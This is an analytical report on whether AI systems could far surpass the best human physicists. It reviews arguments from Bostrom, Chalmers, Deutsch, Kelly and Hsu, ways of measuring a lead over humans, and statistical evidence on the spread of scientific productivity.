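# Can the human peak in a skill be surpassed? Physics research as the test case

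## The question, and what would count as an answer

Much of the worry about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence starts from the assumption that machines could become far better than the best humans at work such as scientific research. In physics, that would mean an AI system outperforming the best human physicist by a wide margin. Physics is well suited to testing this assumption because it has a long record of exceptional individuals, a good part of its work ends in answers that others can check, and AI systems now attempt problems from its research frontier.

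The human peak in a skill means the best performance that any individual human has reached in it without help from AI. A wide margin is a large lead over that peak on a stated measure (there are several, and they can give different results). Headroom is the distance between the human peak and the best performance that the task itself allows. Some tasks have little or none. People can play noughts and crosses perfectly, as AI Impacts (2022), a research group that studies the future of AI, points out, and nobody will ever choose lunch from a menu much better than people already do. Go does have headroom. AI Impacts expects that a wide range of other tasks do too, but says it has seen no careful accounting of how much.

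### Why arguments about risk depend on it

Technology is the link between physics and catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote on Edge that human brain power is arguably the chief factor limiting how fast civilisation develops. If he is right, whoever controls a much better supply of brain power gets new technologies first, including weapons, which can readily give them a strategic advantage. According to Brundage's review *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a single AI project might get so far ahead of the others that it could achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever those goals were.

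The lead in skill may not have to be large. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the Spanish conquistadors, who won dominance with relatively small advantages in science, technology and planning. This is an odd example for a claim about superhuman minds, since the conquistadors had the same kind of brain as the people they conquered. It supports the weaker and perhaps more alarming claim that a modest technological lead can be enough for dominance, and that nobody has to exceed the human peak to get one.

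A cheap machine that merely equals the best human might supply such a lead. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimate the effect for AI research. Their "superhuman AI researcher" does the job only as well as the best human, but 30 times faster, and the company that owns it can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers. They guess that such a system would make AI software improve 25 times as fast as it would with humans alone, and that a system vastly better than the best researcher would make it improve 250 times as fast. They acknowledge that both figures rest largely on intuition, and neither concerns physics, where equipment also limits the pace. Still, anyone who accepts the factor of 25 accepts most of the argument about new technology without assuming that any machine does better work than the best human.

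A wide margin over the best human matters more when rivals have access to the same cheap machines. If every government and large company can rent machines that do research as well as the best human, that skill gives none of them a lead. More computers might give one of them a lead, and better machine researchers would. A wide margin also matters for any discovery that researchers at the human level would never make, however many worked on it.

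Another problem is work that humans cannot check. Cheap parity already causes trouble here because reviewers run out of time. A physicist can perhaps referee one paper a week, but not a thousand. Given enough time, though, that physicist could find a mistake in any of them. With a wide margin, a lifetime might not be long enough, and people would have to take the result on trust or look for some other test. Sometimes a computer program can provide one, by checking every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, no matter how clever its author was, but most arguments in physics are not written that way.

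### Passing the peak, passing it by a lot, passing it soon

People who predict that AI will far surpass the best scientists usually claim that machines can pass the human peak, that they can pass it by a wide margin, and that they will do so soon. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) separates these claims. He uses AI+ to mean a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ to mean one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He treats timing separately, using phrases such as "before long", which he takes to mean within centuries. This report covers whether machines can pass the human peak and by how much, but not when.

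Chalmers also has to assume, at least initially, that intelligence is a single quantity that we can compare between systems. A question about physics avoids that assumption, because we can ask which of two researchers does better physics without settling what intelligence is.

Alan Turing thought in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). Later writers cite the version of this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so this machine would design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He opened the essay by claiming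 that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also attached the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it, which Bostrom keeps but many quotations omit.

Good put the wide margin into his definition. Chalmers starts with a machine only somewhat more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and treats the step from there to a wide margin as a separate premise. This is an improvement because that step can fail. In one of Chalmers's illustrations, each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, without end. Suppose instead that the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. No machine would then be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first, so machines would pass the human peak but stop just beyond it. According to Chalmers, Good expected his machine by 2000. He was wrong about the date,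 but that doesn't affect whether such a machine is possible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) includes a diagram of how much room he thinks lies above the cleverest human. In everyday life, the scale of intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. Yudkowsky's diagram adds a mouse and a chimpanzee and places all four close together towards the left, with a long empty line to their right. He reasons that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and differ by what he calls engine tweaks, whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs from both by much more. He adds that humans evolved to hunt deer and argue over the meat, so a physicist is using the brain for something it was never adapted to do.

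Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky treats this as a failure of imagination, but the two seem to disagree about what the line measures. Einstein and the village idiot are close together if it measures brain design, but far apart if it measures physics produced, since Einstein produced general relativity and the village idiot produced nothing. So the diagram can be right about brains and still leave open how much better physics could get than Einstein's. The mismatch does give Yudkowsky's view some support, because if a few tweaks separate the village idiot from Einstein, a few more might lead to much better physics.

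Bostrom's *Superintelligence* adopted the comparison and built a book-length case around it. Bostrom describes humans as the "stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", which filled the niche because it arrived first. *Superintelligence 5*, an instalment of an online reading guide to the book, summarises the three kinds of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. The first two are extreme cases of matching human ability at low cost, and a physicist can accept both while doubting that machines will ever have better ideas than Einstein's.

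Most early objections to Bostrom concern something other than how far machines could surpass people. Brundage reports two about pace and concentration: the economist Robin Hanson doubted whether one project could outrun the rest of the world, and the researcher Katja Grace found little evidence of a strong tie between funding for a technology and its later rate of progress. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio did address how far machines could go. He suggested that research might run into a wall of exponentially growing complexity, and that humans may face the same wall. Machines would then be about as smart as people, with quicker access to far more knowledge. For physics, this is the serious rival to Bostrom's view. Machines would pass the human peak, or at least equal it cheaply, but their ideas would not be much better than those of the best humans.

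### Four ways to measure a lead

Thorstad (2024), a critic of the whole thesis, describes its conclusion as machines "orders of magnitude more intelligent" than their makers. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, but it is unclear what quantity is being multiplied.

**Time or cost for the same result.** A person needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper, while a pocket calculator gets the same answer at once, so its lead is entirely in time. Such leads can be enormous even when the quality of the result can't be improved. A computer can finish a million perfect games of noughts and crosses while a person plays one. Chalmers does not count extra speed alone as extra intelligence, but it counts fully for anyone worried about who gets a technology first. This measure can't be used when one side never reaches the result.

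One way to compare a machine with the best physicist is by the **share of problems solved**. If the physicist solves 20 problems out of 50 and the machine solves 40, the machine's share is twice as large. Such scores usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Benchmarks work best with verifiable problems, which are well-posed and have answers that people can check against a known result or with a program. Benchmarks also have a ceiling, because a machine that solves all 50 problems gets the same score whether its true lead is narrow or vast.

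The system being tested is often an agent, which is a language model that uses tools (code, search, files) over many steps without a human prompting each one. The harness is the software that runs the model and gives it these tools, and the same model can score differently in different harnesses. Scores also depend on the number of attempts. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts, and pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.2, a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time and ten attempts include at least one success about 89% of the time, but the higher rate is useful only to someone who can tell which answers are right.

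In a head-to-head comparison, referees read pairs of papers on the same question, one by a human and one by a machine, without knowing which is which. Suppose they prefer the machine's paper in 90 pairs out of 100. This comparison needs no answer key and has no fixed set of problems to run out of, but the result depends on the referees' competence. A lopsided result can also come from a small difference in quality, because papers that are only slightly but reliably better would win as often as brilliant ones.

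**Multiples of the gap between a median and a top researcher.** Here differences between humans serve as the ruler. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of how AI research will automate itself, contains the clearest definition of this type. A "superintelligent AI researcher" is a system whose lead over the top human researcher in an AI company's project is twice that researcher's lead over the median one. In symbols:

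s(AI) − s(top) = 2 × (s(top) − s(median))

Each s is a number of standard deviations above the median, where a standard deviation is the usual unit for how far a value lies from a group's average. The median researcher is at zero, so the machine has to be three times as far above the median as the top human. If the top researcher is one in a thousand, that is about 3.1 standard deviations on a bell curve, which puts the machine at about 9.3, a level that roughly one person in 10^20 would reach. That is why the forecasters imagine researchers drawn without limit from parallel Earths.

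Kokotajlo and Lifland's earlier definition instead measured the gap in doublings of the value of a researcher's labour. If the top researcher's work is worth four times the median's (two doublings), the machine's must be worth sixteen times the top researcher's (four doublings). Both definitions use the phrase "twice the gap", but a machine that meets one may not meet the other.

Using either ruler in physics requires defining the median physicist. The best physicist's lead over the median holder of a physics doctorate is larger than their lead over the median professor in a strong department, so the choice changes the target for the machine. The AI Futures Project faces the same problem in defining superintelligence across all professions, and handles it by imagining that everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, had trained for the job in question. Hofstadter's objection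 also applies, because twice the gap is a short step if Einstein is close to ordinary people but a very long one if he is far above them.

### One physicist, and the stages of the work

This report compares AI with the best individual physicist in each skill, working without AI, and not with the whole profession. AI Impacts notes that no one brain can do every task as well as the best brain for that task, but the population of brains together can. An expert on turbulence would struggle with string theory, so a machine that beats the top expert in each field has won two separate comparisons. Outperforming the whole profession is a much higher standard, because thousands of physicists divide up the work, catch one another's errors and try approaches that one person would never get round to. The higher standard does apply to the strategic arguments, since a state competes with the combined research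 establishments of its rivals.

Physics research also has stages. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on research problems, lists the theorist's tasks in order: build a theory of the physical world, ask the right questions of it, turn those questions into concrete calculations, and only then calculate. Physicists then test the results against the world.

Einstein's treatment of Mercury shows all of them. He built general relativity. He asked whether it would explain an old discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, whose closest point to the Sun moves round slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. He turned the question into a calculation by treating Mercury as a small body in the Sun's field and looking for the first correction to Newton's orbit. The correction is an extra turn, on each orbit, of

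6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the long axis of the orbit and e its eccentricity (how elongated it is). For Mercury this adds up to 43 seconds of arc per century. Astronomers had measured the discrepancy decades earlier, so the test took no time at all. To test another prediction, the bending of starlight by the Sun, they had to wait for the eclipse of 1919.

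A lead at one stage of research need not carry over to the next. Chandra and colleagues think that some AI models "may have already surpassed" the best humans at concrete calculation, but they make no such claim about choosing the question. That choice depends on what physicists call taste, the judgement of which questions are worth asking and which lines of work to drop, and it can't be checked against an answer key. Human leads are uneven too. Einstein was years ahead of nearly everyone in building general relativity, but once he had published it others could calculate with it, and Karl Schwarzschild found an exact solution for the field around a star within weeks.

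## What sets the limit of human ability

The best physicist so far may be far below the best physicist possible, for three separate reasons. Einstein was the best of a limited number of people, the human brain had to fit through the birth canal and run on scarce food as it evolved, and evolution shaped it for tasks other than physics. Each reason implies a different amount of room for improvement.

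### The best of a finite sample

A larger sample usually has a higher maximum. Suppose that an ability follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) and that N people each draw a value from it at random. The share of people more than x standard deviations above the average shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/2). The best of N people should stand near the point where that share is one in N. Setting e^(−x²/2) equal to 1/N and solving gives x = √(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. This is a little too high, because the tail of a real bell curve is thinner than the rough formula implies. With a correction for that, the expected maximum is about

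√(2 ln N) − (ln ln N + 1.38) / (2√(2 ln N))

| People in the sample | √(2 ln N) | Expected best, after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 1 million | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 1 billion | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| 1 trillion | 7.4 | 7.1 |

The highest ability in a population rises with the number of people, so the present human peak is not a fixed limit. A world of a trillion people would probably contain a better physicist than any we have had. But the best of a trillion people would be only one standard deviation above the best of a billion, still well short of the AI Futures Project's superintelligent researcher, at about 9.3 standard deviations.

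Most people never get a chance to try, so the sample is also much smaller than the population. The physicist Stephen Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, notes that American adults in 1900 had on average about seven years of schooling. Suppose that one in a thousand of the 1.6 billion people then alive had the opportunity to become a physicist, and that chance alone decided who they were. The expected best among them would be about 5.0 standard deviations above the average, compared with about 6.2 for the best in the whole population.

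Political forecasting gives an idea of what a wider search can find. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes the Good Judgment Project, a contest in which volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile launch. Nobody knew who the best forecasters were until the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues went looking for them. They had no special expertise in most of the subjects, yet they predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other volunteers predicted events 100 days ahead. A newspaper columnist reported that they also beat intelligence analysts with access to secret data by about 30%, although nobody has published the analysts' scores.

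The weakness of the sampling argument is that it uses standard deviations, which rank people but don't measure how much more physics gets done at each step up. If each standard deviation doubled a physicist's output, the best of a trillion people would produce twice as much as the best of a billion. If each multiplied it by ten, the best of a trillion would produce ten times as much. We also don't know that the tail is normal. Test designers scale intelligence scores to fit a bell curve, and they can't check the fit at six standard deviations, where they would need a billion people to find one example. If excellence in physics depends on several traits that multiply together, the far tail could be much longer than the table suggests.

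The average can also rise. According to Hsu, raw scores on some intelligence tests rose by about two standard deviations over roughly a century, and average height in European countries rose by almost as much as nutrition improved. If the most able people had gained as much as everyone else, the peak would have risen by nearly as much as it would if the sample had grown from ten thousand people to a billion. Hsu doubts that they did. Newton, for example, already had far more exposure to abstract ideas than a farm child of his time, so better schooling would have added less to his ability than to the child's.

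### Skull, power supply and working hours

Sampling determines where the best person falls within the range of human ability, while biology does much to set that range. For example, walking upright restricts the width of the birth canal, and a newborn's head, about 35 centimetres around, leaves little room. This limits how large a child's brain can be at birth. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) puts the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability at about 0.4, which means that size accounts for about 16% of the variation in ability between people. A larger skull would probably help, but most of the difference between a good physicist and a poor one has other causes.

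Energy is a tighter constraint. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, which is about 20 of the roughly 100 watts a resting adult uses. Bostrom and colleagues report that a newborn's brain uses 60% of the body's energy. The energy supply limits both how many neurons a brain can have and how often they can fire, and for most of human history people had to hunt or gather more food to increase it.

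Neurons are slow compared with the circuits in a computer, which switch billions of times a second. AI Impacts puts a neuron's maximum at hundreds of firings a second, with signals that travel at hundreds of metres a second. The brain compensates by running billions of neurons in parallel, which works well for recognising a face. It works less well for a long derivation, where extra neurons can't start on one line until the line before it is finished.

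Psychologists usually estimate that working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at that moment, can store between four and seven separate items. An equation with thirty terms doesn't fit. A physicist can write it down, but still takes in only a few terms at a time and may miss a pattern that appears only when all thirty are considered together. Sotala points out that a researcher exploring a side question must also avoid losing track of the main one, whereas a machine might follow several lines of enquiry at once.

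Time also limits human ability. Sleep takes about a third of every day, and a working life of 40 years at 2,000 hours a year comes to 80,000 hours. Before that, every new physicist spends more than twenty years growing up and being educated. Sotala's review of research on expertise suggests why limited time affects the quality of work as well as the quantity. Experts build mental models through practice, and they need feedback to tell the good models from the bad. Physicists appear on a 1992 list, which Sotala reproduces, of professions whose experts perform well. But while a physicist may discover an error in a calculation within a day, a bad choice of research programme may take ten years to recognise, so a physicist gets perhaps four such lessons in a career. Human taste in research may stay weak partly because nobody lives long enough to get much practice at it.

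AI Impacts argues that artificial minds would escape several of these constraints, the head size and the energy budget above all.

### What evolution had no reason to improve

Even within those limits, the brain did not evolve to do physics. Bostrom and colleagues observe that there has been little selection specifically for formal mathematics or literacy, rather than for general learning ability. They would not be surprised if fairly minor changes to the brain greatly improved both mathematics and literacy, perhaps while somewhat weakening smell or the ability to navigate by landmarks.

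Such changes have had no time to spread. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a gene variant that raises its carriers' reproductive success by 0.1% needs 9,200 generations to go from 0.01% of the population to 50%, or about 230,000 years at 25 years per generation. Newton published the *Principia* in 1687, about 14 generations ago. Selection can work much faster when the benefit is large, as it did with the ability to digest milk in adulthood, but after 5,000 to 10,000 years of spreading, only about 35% of the world's adults have that trait. Nobody has suggested that skill with differential equations ever increased people's number of surviving children by a comparable amount.

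*The Wisdom of Nature*, by Bostrom and Sandberg, offers a rule of thumb for when to expect that nature has left room for improvement. The 2021 chapter develops it as the "evolutionary optimality challenge". The challenge is to explain why, if a proposed change to the human body would be beneficial, humans have not already evolved that way. Without a good explanation, we should suspect a hidden drawback. Bostrom and colleagues accept three kinds of explanation.

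Evolution may have left human ability below what is possible for three reasons. First, the trade-offs have changed. Food was scarce when the brain evolved but is now plentiful in rich countries, so a brain that burned more calories might be an advantage today even though it would have been a liability then. Caesarean sections have similarly relaxed the limit on head size. Second, evolution could not produce some improvements because it lacked the materials, as with titanium skeletons or silicon chips, because every intermediate step made things worse, or because there was too little time. Third, evolution favoured whatever left more descendants, and a body that is very good at this may still be poor at things people value, such as general relativity.

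The challenge is about altering human beings, but it also applies to a machine physicist, which seems to meet it because evolution could not use silicon and never selected for skill at physics. Bostrom and colleagues add a condition to the first of these answers, which is that evolution must also have been unable to get the same result by other means. Speed meets this condition, since there was no biological route to circuits that switch a billion times a second. Deeper insight is less clear, because a brain with more of it might well have been possible in ordinary tissue. The case for insight therefore has to rest on evolution having had no reason to select for it.

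### A good design for its budget

The same framework also supports the objection that the brain may already be close to the best anyone could do with 20 watts and a head that size. Evolution has produced systems far more complex than anything engineers have designed, and attempts to improve on them often backfire. It also appears to balance a brain's usefulness closely against the resources it uses. Bats that hunt in uncluttered spaces, which demand less processing, have relatively smaller brains. Sleep serves functions that researchers don't fully understand, so a drug that kept physicists awake might damage whatever sleep protects. Fixing the brain's apparent faults, such as forgetting, distraction and a small working memory, might also remove strengths that depend on them.

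The brain may be near-optimal for its power supply, but that would still leave a great deal of room for improvement, because a computer can use far more power. A computer that draws 20 megawatts has a million times the brain's power supply. Even if it used each watt a thousand times less effectively, it could still do a thousand times as much. A design that is near-optimal for the mix of tasks hunter-gatherers faced is also unlikely to be near-optimal for physics research, a recent task that was hardly part of that mix.

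The objection still matters for cost. If the brain is near the limit of efficiency, a machine that surpasses the best physicist may be expensive to run, and the cheap copies that many arguments about AI assume may be slow to arrive. The objection is also a good reason to distrust quick fixes to human brains.

### Hsu's argument from the genes

Hsu thinks that the human genome allows for abilities far beyond anyone who has lived, without new genes or new materials. He starts from the premise that differences in cognitive ability come from a very large number of gene variants, each with a small effect, and that these effects roughly add up. Family studies give some evidence that they do. Identical twins raised apart have an IQ correlation of 0.77, and ordinary siblings raised apart, who share about half as many of their varying genes, have a correlation of 0.38, almost exactly half.

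Each variant is like a coin toss, with heads for the version that raises ability. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the average is 5,000 heads and the standard deviation is 50, so 10,000 heads would be 100 standard deviations above the average. That result is possible, but so unlikely that it never happens. Using about 10,000 variants, Hsu also arrives at roughly 100 standard deviations. He suggests that John von Neumann, the mathematician whom several Nobel laureates thought quicker than any of them, might have been six standard deviations above the average.

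Hsu's figure of 100 standard deviations is too high by his own assumptions, because for simplicity it ignores his belief that most of the variants are harmful and fairly rare. In his worked example, each variant has a frequency of 10%, so the average person carries 1,000 of the 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 32. Someone with none of them would be about 32 standard deviations above the average. That is about a third of the original estimate, but still more than five times as far above the average as von Neumann.

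Hsu's main claim requires much less than this. He holds that some possible genomes would put their owners as far beyond von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond an ordinary person, or about 12 standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in 10^32 reaches that level, and only about 10^11 people have ever lived, so random mating would practically never produce one. The sampling argument and the genetic argument therefore fit together, because random mating produces people in a narrow band near the middle of what the genes allow, and larger populations widen that band very slowly.

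Breeders have pushed traits in other species beyond their original range. In maize, more than 100 generations of selection for oil content have produced high and low strains that differ by about 32 times the original standard deviation, and progress continues. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm chickens lay almost one a day.

The chickens also show how the argument can fail. A hen needs about a day to form an egg, so breeders will struggle to raise the laying rate much further, however much genetic variation is left. Additive effects can hold across the whole range of existing people but fail well outside it, once some organ reaches a physical limit or increasing one trait starts to damage another. The brain could have such a limit at 8 standard deviations or at 30, and family studies would not reveal it.

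The estimate of 10,000 variants is shaky too. Hsu's team compared the genomes of several thousand people and found that a difference of one standard deviation corresponded to about 40 genetic differences, which is less than the background uncertainty of 50 to 100 that they estimated. Hsu argues that a number much larger than 10,000 would have shown up clearly, but this is informal evidence from lecture notes. A smaller number would reduce the headroom only in proportion to its square root. With 2,500 variants instead of 10,000, the headroom would be 16 standard deviations instead of 32.

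I would not rely on any of these totals, which have no clear meaning as amounts of physics. But the more modest conclusion looks sound, because it would be a strange coincidence if the luckiest combination of genes among the people born so far were also the best available.

### Kelly: no single scale, no known direction

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence is a bundle of many kinds of thinking, not a single scale that extends beyond humans. No measurement ranks the minds of a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are cleverer than people. Engineers cannot optimise everything at once, so Kelly expects specialised minds to outperform a general one at each task. He also sees no evidence that any of these abilities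 can grow for ever. Since temperature, space and speed all seem to be finite, he thinks intelligence probably is too, and he asks, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?"

Speed is a poor example for Kelly's purpose, because its limit, the speed of light, is about 25 million times as fast as the best human sprinter. Showing that a scale has a limit doesn't show that we are near it. The many dimensions he describes also make it less likely that humans are at the maximum, because we would have to be at the maximum of every one. He agrees that calculators and search engines have already passed us on some.

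Kelly's point about specialists does little to show that machines cannot surpass the human peak in physics. A machine built for physics could lack skill in poetry and navigation, and several specialised machines could divide the subject between them. Kelly expects future machines to exceed human thinking in many dimensions, and he concedes at the end that he could be wrong about the rest.

His argument is stronger against anyone who treats "smarter" as a quantity that can simply be increased, because nobody has identified a single ability that improves every stage of physics research when there is more of it.

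### Deutsch: faster but no deeper

Kelly denies that human minds are general-purpose, but David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, holds that they are as general as any mind can be. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *David Deutsch*, he argues from the theory of computation that the brain is a universal computer, able to run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. He concludes that the only hardware limits are speed and memory, and that people can add more of both. If some thought seemed to need a special piece of brain, an artificial device could compute the same signals in its place.

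Deutsch extends this from computing to understanding. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond us, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies in *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage reproduced in the forum thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers will get us past it, just as pencil and paper have for centuries. If it is anything else, Rees is claiming that there is part of the world we could not explain even in principle, which Deutsch regards as an appeal to the supernatural. In Deutsch's view, humans are "universal explainers", so any true AI would be one too. It might reach an explanation sooner than we would, but it could not reach one that is closed to us.

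Patel objects that people differ enormously. He says that between 21% and 24% of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence, and he finds it hard to believe that they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answers that, brain damage aside, such differences are in the software, meaning the ideas, interests and habits a person has acquired. When Patel brings up the similarity of identical twins raised apart, Deutsch suggests that it could come from some feature of their upbringing that researchers have not thought to control for.

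That dispute matters less here than it seems. If Einstein's advantage was in his software, then software makes an enormous difference to physics, and a machine might have better software than he had. Deutsch's argument gives no reason to think that a human brain has already acquired the best program for doing physics.

The replies in the forum thread challenge the step from computing to understanding. One commenter argues that because real brains have finite memory, a limit on quantity becomes a limit on which theories a person can entertain. Another considers Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. If a person follows a calculation too large to hold in mind, the understanding may belong to the person and the paper together, or to nobody. The commenter accepts that gradual additions to his brain might let a future version of him understand anything, but says that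 version could not explain it to him now, just as he could not explain the use of group theory in semiconductors to his kindergarten self.

Deutsch can accept much of this, because his claim is about what people could understand with unlimited additions to their speed and memory, while the human peak is what one person has done in one lifetime without AI. His argument counts against the idea that some physics is beyond human understanding however much help and time people have, but not against Bostrom's quality superintelligence, which only has to do work that humans *in practice* cannot.

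Deutsch's view allows for a lead like Einstein's. Other physicists could understand general relativity once Einstein had published it, and on Deutsch's view any of them could in principle have found it. A machine as far ahead of Einstein as he was of those physicists would be no deeper in Deutsch's sense, but it would still far surpass the human peak.

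## How far the best scientists stand above the rest

If Einstein came close to the limit of what any mind can do in physics, other scientists' achievements should show signs of that limit. The top scientists should be bunched together, as in an easy exam where many pupils get full marks and the best can't pull ahead of the merely good. Extra ability should also stop bringing extra achievement. Both happen in noughts and crosses, where every careful adult plays perfectly and a gift for mathematics is no help.

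Some jobs do have a ceiling of this kind. On an assembly line, for example, even the quickest worker can't go faster than the belt. Aguinis and colleagues (2015), in *Personnel Psychology*, linked lower ceilings on output to a smaller proportion of stars, people who produce far more than their colleagues.

A badly chosen test can also make it look as if there is a ceiling. By high school, nearly all Americans who will go on to earn doctorates in engineering or physical science score close to the maximum on college entrance exams, so those exams can't separate a good future physicist from a great one. Better evidence comes from measures on which top performers still differ, such as publications, citations and patents, or scores on the same entrance exams taken at age twelve.

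### Shockley's eight factors

In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, William Shockley (1957) measured the productivity of staff at large government, industrial and university laboratories by counting their published papers. Some of them produced new science at least fifty times as fast as others. He pointed out that people differ much less in how fast they run a mile or speak. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) describes a typical laboratory where more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years and a very small fraction wrote most of the papers.

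Shockley found that the logarithm of the publication rate follows a bell curve, so the rate itself has a log-normal distribution. Each standard deviation above the median therefore multiplies output by a fixed factor. If that factor is two, a researcher three standard deviations above the median publishes eight times as much as the median researcher, and one four standard deviations above publishes sixteen times as much, so the gaps in output widen toward the top.

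His explanation was that a scientist has to do several things well to publish a paper, and he listed eight: think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write it up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper, and persist with the changes the journal asks for. If output is the product of these eight abilities, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve.

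Because the factors multiply, modest advantages in each can produce a large one overall. A scientist who is 50% better than a colleague on each of the eight factors produces 1.5^8, or about 26 times as much. A single severe weakness can also offset strengths in the other factors. Someone who is twice as good on seven factors but only a tenth as good on the eighth produces 2^7 × 0.1, or 12.8 times as much as the colleague. If the eighth factor is a hundredth as good, that falls to 1.3 times as much, and at a thousandth the colleague produces nearly eight times as much. This matters for AI systems because their skill is uneven across the stages of research.

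Under the same model, a machine could far surpass the best human scientist without beating the best humans at any single step. Suppose that the eight abilities vary independently and that each standard deviation on an ability multiplies output by 1.3. A scientist whose output is three standard deviations above the median (about one in 740) produces about 9 times as much as the median scientist, but is on average only about one standard deviation above the median on each ability. Someone three standard deviations above the median on all eight would produce 1.3^24, or about 540 times as much. Only about one person in 10^23 would be that good at all eight, although one in 740 is that good at any given one. In reality the abilities are probably somewhat correlated, so the best scientists would already be strong on most of them and the gap would be smaller.

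Shockley also suggested that the rate of invention may depend on how many ideas a scientist can hold in mind at once. Suppose a discovery requires combining four particular ideas. A person who can hold four ideas can consider one combination of four at a time. With five ideas there are 5 combinations, with six there are 15, and with seven there are 35. Human working memory is usually estimated at four to seven items, so a person at the top of that range could consider 35 times as many combinations as a person at the bottom. A machine that could hold thirty ideas could consider 27,405, but it would also have to discard far more useless ones.

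Neither explanation follows from the data alone. Zener fitted figures from Los Alamos, one of the laboratories Shockley studied, with three qualities instead of eight. Having 50% more of each of three qualities gives only 3.4 times the output. Luck can also produce a log-normal spread if each success makes the next more likely. Suppose two equally able physicists start together, and one happens to win an early grant that leads to better students, more papers and further grants. If that physicist's output grows 10% a year faster than the other's, it will be 6.7 times as large after twenty years.

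Counting papers is also a poor way to measure insight. Half of Shockley's eight factors concern writing and publishing, and a scientist can score well by dividing one result into five papers. An ecologist who admires the study warns in a blog post, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, that it contains the roots of the eugenic views for which Shockley later became notorious. That is a good reason to be cautious about his assumption that publication rates reflect a basic mental attribute. The laboratory data show a wide spread with no bunching, but not how much of it is due to ability.

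### A stable factor and a lot of luck

Citations are a somewhat better measure of importance than the number of papers. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, started with 236,884 physicists who published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010. They focused on 2,887 who had careers of at least 20 years, wrote at least ten papers and never went more than five years without one. Only 5% of these physicists ever wrote a paper that received 200 or more citations in its first ten years.

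Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Frank Wilczek won the Nobel Prize in Physics for the first paper he published, while the chemist John Fenn did his prize-winning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. Most physicists publish their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers because they write more of their papers in those years. The researchers got the same pattern when they shuffled each person's papers at random.

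This would be surprising if physicists learned from experience which problems to choose, because their later papers should then do better. But it fits the suggestion that physicists get too few lessons in choosing research programmes to improve much at it.

Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which every physicist draws papers from the same pool and some simply draw more often. It failed, because the physicists who wrote the most-cited papers also tended to do well with their other papers. The researchers therefore gave each physicist a personal factor, Q:

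citations of a paper = Q × p

p is the potential of the project, which is a matter of luck in the model, and Q measures how well the physicist turns projects into papers that others cite. Three physicists who had each written about 100 papers had Q values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. A physicist with a Q of 1.2 who writes 100 papers can expect the best of them to get about 30 citations, compared with 250 for a physicist with a Q of 10. Writing twice as many papers would add about 7 citations to the first physicist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's.

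Q also changes little over a career. Sinatra and colleagues compared Q in the first and second halves of 823 careers with at least 50 papers each, and in 95% of them the difference was no larger than chance would produce. Ranking physicists by Q identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations, and ranking them by number of papers did worst.

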